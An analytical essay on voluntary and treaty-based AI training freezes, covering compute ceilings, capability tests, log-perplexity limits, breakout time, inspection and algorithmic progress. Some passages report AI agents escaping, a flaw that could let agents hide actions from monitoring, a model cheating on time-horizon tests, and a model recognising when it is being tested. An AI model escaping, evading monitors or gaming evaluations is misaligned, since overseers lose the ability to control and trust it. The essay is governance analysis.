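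The evaluators Anthropic has let into its offices could settle the question if they saw the training schedule before it changed. METR's stay, from 12 August to 29 October, ended before the original start date in November. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. thezvi thinks the AI companies are giving evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

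OpenAI's pauses were no easier to follow from outside. It disclosed the two-week halt on 18 August, in a post written in the past tense. After a later pause, it resumed training on 1 October but, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) records, said so only on 23 October. For those 22 days, twice the length of the pause itself, anyone relying on its public statements had reason to think that training was still paused.

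The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. They found several new vulnerabilities, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches when they reported on 22 October. Outside reviewers can evidently find weaknesses when a company gives them access, but no company has yet asked them to certify that a training run has stopped.

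### What rivals did meanwhile

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began and ten days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Business Standard reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position.

Google has been the most active developer during Anthropic's delay. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay from Freedom Bunker, says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. These releases show that Google was not holding back products, but they do not show whether it changed its plans for training the next model, because the released models had already been trained.

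Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, though Tech Trenches notes that a major index provider added the stock that day, which forced index funds to buy it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want rules that bind their competitors too. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic calls on AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. Tech Trenches dismissed the pledge Anthropic made in June, arguing that the company would never have to keep it because it applied only if every rival did the same. The Indian Express reports that in September Amodei still argued that American companies should not slow down alone if Chinese ones were free to advance. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating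 the pace across companies and countries. On 30 November OpenAI called for common standards so that cautious companies do not lose out.

The November delay goes further than the June pledge because Anthropic did not wait for anyone else. But it is short compared with the lead that Amodei says American companies have over Chinese ones. A company can slow down alone for roughly as long as its lead lasts, so a lead of a few months does not allow a freeze of several years. Voluntary pauses of this kind are therefore likely to stay short, even if the people who order them are sincere.

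### Grounds for stopping and for starting again

OpenAI stopped because its agents had escaped and its next model looked dangerous. Anthropic's November delay happened because the company decided to raise its own standards. Neither company has set itself a risk allowance, so neither acted because one had run out.

Amodei objects to thinking about total risk as if building AI were like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers can change the odds. He is right that developers' choices affect the risk rate, but a risk allowance doesn't assume that the rate is constant.

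RogerDearnaley, another LessWrong commenter, explains why a company that takes the danger seriously might continue. By his account, Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of disaster at 15 to 25%. If things would go well 80% of the time with Anthropic moving quickly but only 60% of the time with a rival in front, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome. The comparison is sound, but it sets no upper limit on risk. It would favour continuing at a 90% risk of disaster if the rival's risk were 95%. A risk allowance would forbid that, because it caps the total risk however bad the alternative is.

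Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi objects that he does not explain how the company would find this out. The condition for ending the present delay is just as vague, because Anthropic has not published a test for whether its progress by January is good enough.

Once a risk allowance has run out, passing even a well-defined security test would not be enough to resume training. OpenAI restarted training after it had patched its systems and improved its monitoring. These changes lowered the risk rate from then on but did not reduce the risk the company had already taken in July and September. If that risk had used up an allowance, OpenAI could have resumed on 1 October only if new evidence showed that the earlier risk had been smaller than analysts thought, or if the body that set the limit had agreed to raise it.

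## Choosing what to hold fixed, and checking it

OpenAI and Anthropic could pause without setting a ceiling because each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. A freeze that binds every developer needs a ceiling that a regulator can define and check new models against. The regulator could limit training compute, a model's test scores, or how accurately its base model predicts text. It could also set the ceiling low enough that a developer who broke the rules would still need years to build something catastrophic.

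### Training compute

A developer counts training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and by the number of seconds they run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second in training. A thousand of them would reach 10^24 operations in about 12 days and 10^26 in about three years.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty based on this measure. The treaty, meant for a coalition led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Post-training of older models would be capped at 10^23,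 because otherwise a developer could keep improving a model much larger than any it could lawfully build from scratch.

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 use compute to decide which developers have extra duties, but neither caps the size of a training run. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and California's is 10^26, counting later fine-tuning as well as pretraining. A US federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, also starts at 10^26, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that federal rules start at 10^25, but only for developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

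| Rule | Training operations | What happens above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, new models | 10^22 | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| Draft treaty, post-training of older models | 10^23 | Ban |
| Draft treaty, new models | 10^24 | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25, plus revenue or spending | Risk reports, an outside evaluator, and a government power to block risky models |
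| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The model counts as a frontier model |
| FRONTIER bill | 10^26 | Transparency reports and incident reporting |

The treaty's ban starts at 10^24 operations, a hundred times below California's threshold, and would hold new models well below the present frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using both, but nobody could train a replacement at the same scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. They also expect training methods to improve before any treaty takes effect, so 10^24 operations would by then produce a more capable model than they do today. A freeze at the present frontier would need a much higher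 limit, and improving methods would also allow more capable models under that limit over time.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, accept that compute is an indirect proxy for risk but still prefer it to tests as the trigger for a pause. An authority can count operations before a dangerous ability appears, whereas tests find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. Because training methods improve, they propose that a panel of experts regularly run a broad set of tests and adjust the ceiling when a model matches an earlier record with less compute. If a model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations did as well as the best ones trained with 10^24, the panel might halve the ceiling.

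The panel would have to act quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the AI Act, which lets the European Commission change the EU's threshold without full parliamentary approval. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) likewise calls for a way to update any compute threshold. It is still unclear which tests the panel should use, and because tests are imprecise, the group would want a substantial safety margin. If the panel keeps adjusting the ceiling in this way, the ceiling is in effect a limit on capability, set in operations because they are easier to police.

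Outsiders can seldom count a company's operations from public information. Scher and colleagues found confident estimates for only some notable models, because developers publish so little. Inspectors with access to the hardware would do better, since frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The draft treaty therefore forbids anyone to gather more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at the speed assumed above, would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24.

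### Tested capability

A test measures what a model can do, regardless of the data, computation and clever training that produced it. Amodei prefers this approach to compute caps. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that his November essay proposes letting regulators block unacceptably risky models, and stopping the training or deployment of any model that passes certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency, such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would set the thresholds, and Amodei doesn't suggest values for them. The framework Anthropic published in June started from compute but was meant to move to capability thresholds later, because the company expects dangerous models to need less and less computation.

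thezvi complains that Anthropic prefers tests of capability to other measures but has not named a specific one. Choosing one is difficult, partly because tests wear out. Researchers used one set of benchmarks for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and by the time of GPT-4 models had largely saturated them, which means that they scored so close to the maximum that the results no longer told a better model from a worse one. If a freeze tied its ceiling to a test that models had nearly saturated, a much more capable model could score the same as the one that set the ceiling. The regulator would have to introduce harder tests during the freeze and decide what score on the new test corresponds to the old ceiling.

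Scoring is another problem. METR, the nonprofit that studied Anthropic's research speed, also measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. With a 40-hour ceiling, the model would be legal under the first scoring rule and far over the limit under the other two.

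A model that cheats on a test has not shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its skill. But finding a way around a test can also take skill, and regulators would worry about that kind of behaviour. For a freeze, the choice of scoring rule matters less than whether the regulator settles it beforehand and applies it both to the model that sets the ceiling and to every model later compared with that ceiling. This would not make the measurement accurate, but it would remove the easiest argument over whether a new model had exceeded the limit.

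Tests also come late, because a developer can test a model only after training at least part of it. A test may therefore reveal that a model has passed the ceiling only after the fact. Testing at intervals during training would shorten the delay. A developer can tell clearly before a run starts whether it would exceed a compute limit, which is one reason a regulator might want both a compute limit and tests.

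Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that contested judgment calls about which models to block are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so poorly developed. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Lifland is part of AI Futures Project, which would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research.

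An outsider with access to a model can repeat a test much more easily than they can reconstruct how the developer trained it. But a ceiling would give developers, who normally benefit from high scores, a reason to want low ones. Independent evaluators would therefore have to run the tests themselves, keep the questions secret, and work hard to bring out everything the model can do. Even this may not be enough if models recognise that they are being tested, as Astra often did.

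### Log-perplexity

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed a measurement that does not depend on any particular task. A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability p, its error on that token is −ln p. Log-perplexity is the average error over all N tokens of a text:

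L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Pretraining consists largely of adjusting a model's weights to reduce its cross-entropy loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) dates the proposal to 22 November. In the post, OpenAI published its base models' scores on internal code that it had kept out of their training. The third column below converts each score into the typical probability the model gave the correct token (a geometric average, assuming natural logarithms).

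| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| A future model | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | New capabilities that nobody has identified |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for example by finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes out.

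A limit on log-perplexity would suit a freeze in some ways. A developer can measure log-perplexity on the base model, before post-training and long before release. Better training methods lower the score just as extra computation does, so a company that found a way to train with less compute would still reach the limit at the same score. Pachocki expects such discoveries to come faster as AI contributes more to pretraining research. He says AI has already made meaningful design contributions to OpenAI's most recent models, and that a flood of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, considers perplexity much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

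Pachocki lists four weaknesses himself. One is that companies use different evaluation texts and different mixtures of training data, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI's figures come from code, and a rival that trained on less code would look weaker than it is. Scores also depend on how a company splits text into tokens. Suppose one company's tokens average four bytes of text and another's average three. If the first company's model scored 0.8 nats per token and the second's scored 0.6, both would predict the text equally well, at about 0.29 bits per byte.

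Microsoft has shown that models from different companies can be compared under favourable conditions. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's evaluation set and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the GPT-5.6 Sol base model. The two companies use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the scores are directly comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, said that other companies may need to report bits per byte and that the industry will need different evaluation texts. There are also questions about OpenAI's own series. thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4, and that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the evaluation set is small.

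The score also doesn't correspond to any ability that people care about. Pachocki argues that new abilities have appeared as the score fell, though nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made the same observation as a criticism. A regulator who set the ceiling at 0.70 could therefore say that something new might appear beyond it, but not what it would be or whether it would be dangerous. thezvi adds that the correlation may mean less than it seems, because nearly everything about these models has been improving at the same time. Three or four points on one company's curve are also weak evidence for predicting the next point.

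For a freeze, the most important weakness of log-perplexity is that it misses improvements made outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its score. thezvi thinks the measure leaves out at least half the picture, noting that OpenAI's base models scored about the same from GPT-4 until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A freeze based on log-perplexity alone would have permitted all of OpenAI's post-training progress in that period. Pachocki concedes that new methods can blur the distinction between training phases, and a regulator would need an agreed point at which a base model counts as finished.

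Finally, nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the floor is above zero. As models approach it, the score will fall more slowly, and Pachocki expects each small improvement to bring a larger gain in intelligence. A model that improved from 0.76 to 0.70 would have removed more than a third of the removable error if the floor were 0.6, but only a sixth if it were 0.4. Planning a series of limits at equal steps is therefore risky, because the later steps might permit much larger jumps in capability than the earlier ones.

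An outsider could check a developer's score with fairly little compute by running the base model on a confidential text and averaging the errors. But the developer would have to provide access to the base model, which companies rarely do. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, no other company's scores were available the day after the proposal. Microsoft has since published one, though that is a much smaller step than accepting a limit. thezvi wants Anthropic to publish its figures too, but thinks securities law may prevent this until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share offering ends.

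OpenAI's leaders took up the idea eight days later. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, published their statement a few hours after Amodei's second essay, according to UA.News. OpenAI proposes "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) may become. It argues that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Developers would need to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, which they would define mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. To pass the first, they would have to meet conditions on how well people can monitor the model.

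The statement gives no figure for any threshold. Perplexity alone cannot express how far a model exceeds people, because it has no human reference point. The company acknowledges that applying the standards will require some judgment. The scheme could produce either a slowdown or a freeze. If developers met each condition soon after reaching the limit, they would hardly stop, but if nobody found a reliable way to monitor the models, the first limit would become a freeze.

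### Breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. Arms-control specialists call this interval breakout time, and some supporters of an AI pause want to set the ceiling the same way. They ask how long a skilled, well-resourced team would need to get from the models the freeze permits to one that could seize control from people on its own or help an individual carry out a mass-casualty attack.

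Breakout time depends on how good the permitted models are, how many chips one organisation may hold, and which training methods are public. If somebody published a much more efficient training method, a regulator could keep breakout time constant by lowering the ceiling, withdrawing the strongest model or reducing the number of chips that any developer may hold. Regulators who limit only compute or test scores might pick a level that is safe in itself but from which a rule-breaker could reach a dangerous level in months.

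The comparison with uranium is imperfect because a capable AI model speeds up work on the next one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not help anyone enrich the other half. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous model may therefore take less time than the fifth before it. Estimates of research speed already vary widely. METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up over a year is 1.3 to 3 times, so a project that would have taken a team 24 months at the old speed would now take 8 to 18 months, or less if the team used each improved model to build the next.

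One supporter of the idea suggests a breakout time of at least two to three years, so that even if the estimate were badly wrong, governments would still have about a year to detect a breach and respond. But the same supporter thinks that fully automated AI research may be only one to two years away. If so, a ceiling at today's frontier would already leave too little breakout time. The regulator would have to destroy or lock away some existing models before the freeze could begin, and people would lose models they already use.

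An inspector can count chips and list the permitted models, but breakout time is a forecast. Two governments could agree on every fact and still give estimates that differ by a factor of three, so breakout time would make a poor legal limit. It is more useful for choosing the limits on compute, chips and capability that inspectors would then enforce.

### Telling training from serving

Whichever measure a freeze used, an inspector would have to find out what the chips are being used for. This would be easiest if a halt covered serving as well as training, because most frontier chips would then be idle and the inspector could confirm that they draw little power. If a halt stopped all training but left existing models in service, the chips would stay on, and the inspector would have to tell training from serving. Under a freeze, the inspector would also have to tell permitted training from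 forbidden training.

Pretraining looks quite different from serving. Pretraining uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results and update one model's weights, while in serving, small groups of chips each answer separate requests without changing the weights. Large pretraining runs also last for weeks or months, so inspectors have plenty of time to notice one.

Reinforcement learning is much harder to distinguish from serving. When a model attempts its practice tasks, the chips do the same kind of computation as when it answers users, and if the tasks are long, these attempts can take up most of the computation. Companies also run models for their own testing and research, which looks similar. A freeze may permit some reinforcement learning, in which case detecting it doesn't show that anyone has broken the rules.

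The amounts of computation involved are also small compared with what a large company uses. At the speed assumed earlier, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach the draft treaty's entire limit for post-training an older model, 10^23 operations, in about 17 minutes. Inspectors would need reliable records of what each group of chips was running and for how long, because a building's total computation would not show whether a company had stayed within the limit.

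Scher and colleagues' proposal starts with locating the chips. Coalition governments would find existing ones through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The governments would track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because few companies make them. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms that could report what kind of work the chips were doing, allowing freer use with fewer visits.

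Al Ramiah and colleagues would build some limits into the hardware itself. These include a cap on the number of operations, a licence that a chip needs to keep working, and restrictions on how many chips can connect to each other or which models they can run. The group compares hardware limits to payroll tax, which an employer withholds before anyone can evade it, and inspections to later tax audits. It acknowledges that not all of these mechanisms are ready, particularly those that require hardware changes. A freeze that began soon would therefore have to depend mostly on people and records.

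These checks are better at detecting a large unauthorised run than at judging an update to a model already in service. An inspector could confirm from a model's weights that it had changed, but would then have to test it against the ceiling. That testing has all the difficulties of tested capability, and may be needed every few weeks for every major developer. A full stop avoids most of this work.

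Closer inspection also exposes more secrets. To judge whether a training run is lawful, an inspector may need to see the data, the method and the resulting model, which companies and governments most want to protect. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposed treaty. Under it, the United States and China would each verify compliance independently, since neither would trust the other's word. Inspectors from a rival country would see more valuable material under a freeze than under a full stop, because the companies they visit would still be improving their products.

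## How cheaper training erodes a compute ceiling

Even if inspectors caught every training run above a compute ceiling, new models would still get better, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. This is called algorithmic progress. Researchers change a model's architecture (the way it arranges its calculations), clean up its training data, or choose a better balance between the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. A better rule for that balance, published in 2022, cut the compute needed for the largest models by a factor of two to four, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). A developer at the ceiling could have immediately used the rule to train a better model with the same number of operations.

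### Effective compute at a fixed ceiling

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If methods become g times more efficient each year and the ceiling stays at C operations, a run at the ceiling after t years has an effective compute of

C × g^t

If training efficiency improves by a factor of g = 3 each year, a run of 10^25 operations two years into a freeze would produce roughly the model that 9 × 10^25 operations would have produced on the first day. At a yearly factor of g, efficiency improves by a factor of F in ln F / ln g years.

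Ho and colleagues estimated g from past language models. They collected more than 400 models with published or newly measured scores on standard collections of text, and had the details they needed for about 230 of them. A model's error in predicting text falls as developers give it more weights and more training data. The group fitted a formula for this relationship in which each weight and each piece of data counts for more every year, as if the model were larger and trained on more text. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights times data, so multiplying the two yearly gains gives the yearly gain in effective compute. The group compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the scores of models left out of the fit.

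"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023. This makes g, the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year, about 2.7. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time, roughly 5 to 14 months, corresponds to a g from 5.3 down to 1.8.

This estimate covers only pretraining. Epoch AI, the research group where most of its authors worked, put g at about 6 in December 2025, with a range of 1 to 50. If g is 1, methods do not improve and a fixed ceiling works as intended. In the same month, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated a g of 16 to 60 for catching up, which is how fast the compute needed for a given capability level falls after someone has first reached it.

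The table shows how long a 25-fold gain would take at each rate. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 25 times as much training compute as GPT-4 (5 × 10^26 operations versus 2 × 10^25).

| Estimate | Yearly gain (g) | Time to a 25-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3 | 2.9 years |
| Epoch AI, central | 6 | 1.8 years |
| Epoch AI, low | 1 | Never |
| Epoch AI, high | 50 | 10 months |
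| Institute researcher, catching up | 16 to 60 | 14 to 9 months |

If a ceiling had stopped developers from training any model with more compute than GPT-4, better methods would have made up for Grok 4's extra compute in about three years at g = 3, or in less than two at g = 6. Matching Grok 4 itself would have taken longer, because it came out 28 months after GPT-4 and also benefited from the better methods found in that time. Adding those 28 months gives 5.3 years at g = 3 and 4.1 years at g = 6. If a freeze left g unchanged, a fixed ceiling would cut the speed of progress roughly in half.

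### Leaders move ahead and others catch up

Cheaper training lets the leading companies train models beyond the level a freeze was supposed to hold, and lets everyone else reach that level for less money. Pilz, Heim and Brown call these the performance effect and the access effect in a paper on compute efficiency and the spread of AI capabilities. They expect the companies with the most compute to stay ahead, because the same methods improve their models too.

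That advantage would shrink under a common ceiling. Leaders normally combine better methods with ever larger training runs, but under a freeze, any developer that can afford a run at the ceiling could use as much compute on a single model as the leaders can. The leaders would keep their secret methods, data and experience.

The number of developers that can reach the frozen level could also grow quickly. If the ceiling were Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations, a thousand H100 chips, at the rough speed of 10^15 operations per second used earlier, would need 16 years to reach it. After two years at g = 16, matching Grok 4 would take about 2 × 10^24 operations, which those chips could perform in 23 days. At g = 60, the run would take less than two days. Even if followers gained only the threefold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues found, it would take less than two years.

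Followers probably improve faster than leaders because they can train on a stronger model's outputs, copy published methods and avoid the leaders' failed experiments. Some of these advantages would fade if the leaders stopped advancing, since there would be nothing new to copy. But followers can catch up without exceeding a fixed compute ceiling, because each of their training runs uses less compute than the run that set the ceiling.

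*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes the different dangers the two effects create. When the leaders' models improve quickly, laws and safety measures fall behind, a problem the paper calls adaptation lag. When capabilities spread, more people can misuse them and more developers have to agree on any joint precaution. Thieves might also steal a model that can then improve itself further. The paper notes that spread can also strengthen defences and prevent a few companies from holding all the power, but it advises caution until society has shown it can withstand catastrophic attacks.

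### A ceiling that falls

To hold effective compute constant, an authority would have to divide the ceiling by g every year, leaving it at C / g^t after t years. The table starts from 5 × 10^26 operations.

| Years into the freeze | Ceiling at g = 3 | Ceiling at g = 6 | Ceiling at g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 8.3 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
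| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^20 |

An authority that only wants to keep the leaders from advancing could use a rate of 3 or 6. If it also wants to keep new developers from reaching the original level, it needs a rate of 16 or more. At that rate, the ceiling would drop in the third year below 10^24 operations, the level at which the draft treaty's ban begins.

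Low ceilings are also harder to police. The draft treaty would let anyone hold 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. After five years at g = 6, those chips could reach the lowered ceiling in about six and a half weeks, and at g = 16 in about eight hours. The authority would have to reduce the number of unmonitored chips allowed as it lowered the ceiling, and would eventually be inspecting universities and small businesses.

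The expert panel that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would learn of a better method only after somebody had used it. If g were 6, effective compute would grow sixfold between annual meetings, but only about 1.6-fold between quarterly ones. Misjudging g would do more damage over time. If the panel assumed 3 and the true figure was 6, the effective compute it allowed would double every year and reach 25 times the original level in 4.6 years, even though the panel had cut the ceiling on schedule.

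A panel could estimate the rate better with measurements from inside the companies. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's researchers saw Anthropic's historical figures on algorithmic efficiency in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The panel would face the same problem, since a detailed public explanation for a lower ceiling could teach every developer how to train more cheaply. It would need the power to see company data and permission to keep its reasons secret, and that secrecy would make its decisions harder to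 challenge.

### Whether methods would keep improving

The formula assumes that g stays the same when training runs stop growing, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that how much compute a new method saves depends on the scale of the run. In tests at the level of a model trained with about 10^15 operations, which an H100 performs in a second, all the later inventions tested together cut the compute needed by only a factor of 7.9 compared with a basic LSTM, an older type of language model. If the compute needed had halved every 8.4 months at every scale, it would have fallen by a factor of tens of thousands from 2012 to 2023.

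Most of the gain appears at larger scales. For models of the size developers were training in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest.

This makes past estimates of g an uncertain guide to a freeze. Suppose an architecture halves the compute needed at a scale of 10^22 operations, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. At 10^26 operations, it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 32. Measured efficiency would therefore rise 16-fold as developers moved from the smaller scale to the larger one, even if nobody improved the architecture. Gains of this kind would stop once a ceiling kept runs from growing.

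Because of the same effect, lowering the ceiling would reduce effective compute by more than the simple formula implies. In this example, cutting the ceiling from 10^26 to 10^24 operations would reduce raw compute 100-fold and the architecture's advantage from 32-fold to 8-fold, so effective compute would fall 400-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues also think progress is less steady than a constant yearly rate implies, with long periods of small refinements and rare changes of architecture. A three-year freeze might pass without any major discovery, or a single discovery might undo it in a few months. If a panel lowered the ceiling on a fixed schedule, the limit would be too strict in the first case and far too lenient in the second.

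Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and a limit on the size of a run does not limit how many smaller runs they can do. At the speed assumed earlier, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 operations in under three hours, or about 3,000 such runs in a year. A freeze would also free up compute for experiments, because companies could no longer use it for larger models. However, nobody could lawfully test a method that helps only in runs above the ceiling.

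*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several things that could slow research even if AI did most of it, but treats none of them as decisive. Each discovery might be harder than the last, experiments might cost too much, and companies would have to retrain models from scratch to use what they learned. METR likewise found no evidence at Anthropic that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would hold back progress over the next 12 months. But METR changed its view of these limits several times during its stay and isn't confident in the conclusion. It was also studying a company that was free to train larger models, so its finding is weak evidence about what would happen if training runs stopped growing.

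CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* quotes METR as confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Steady growth in compute could still account for a good part of the progress itself.

Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, training compute grew about fourfold a year, so with g = 3, effective compute grew about 12-fold a year. If test scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace of improvement would require effective compute to grow about 144-fold a year. With training compute still growing fourfold, g would have to be roughly 36. At METR's low estimate of 1.3 times the old pace, g would be about 6.

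The figure of 36 probably overstates the gain in pretraining, because post-training also raises test scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers produce mostly through post-training. But the calculation suggests that an authority should not rely on g = 3 just because that was the rate before 2023.

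### Existing models as researchers

Under a freeze, developers could still use their best models to look for cheaper training methods. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Critics cite this figure against the company in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Neither that figure nor OpenAI's claim of three days of agent work per human day shows how much faster research is going overall.

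The growth in code output also doesn't show conclusively how much coding agents help researchers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's production code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued from this that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output. His argument assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and he acknowledged that others at METR disagree.

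Staff gave even higher estimates in informal Slack polls, where employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised the sample size and framing of the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report.

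Anthropic's own measurements were lower. In September it had found no sustained twofold speed-up, and thezvi says the Opus 5.5 system card estimated at least 1.5 times. METR's November report put the rate of improvement since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the Haiku 5.5 system card had given 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it included new, unreleased Anthropic models. METR also warned that the index counts tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

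METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it is very uncertain about that number. If the best model stopped improving, researchers could keep the speed they had gained but would no longer get a faster assistant every few months. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His trend depends on better models replacing older ones. Under a strict freeze, the share of work Claude could lead would grow only as staff gave it better tools, learned to use it better or trained it further.

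METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help, though it saw some signs that such contributions would soon matter more. A ceiling at the present level might therefore preserve the need for human researchers, which would be a large benefit if it held.

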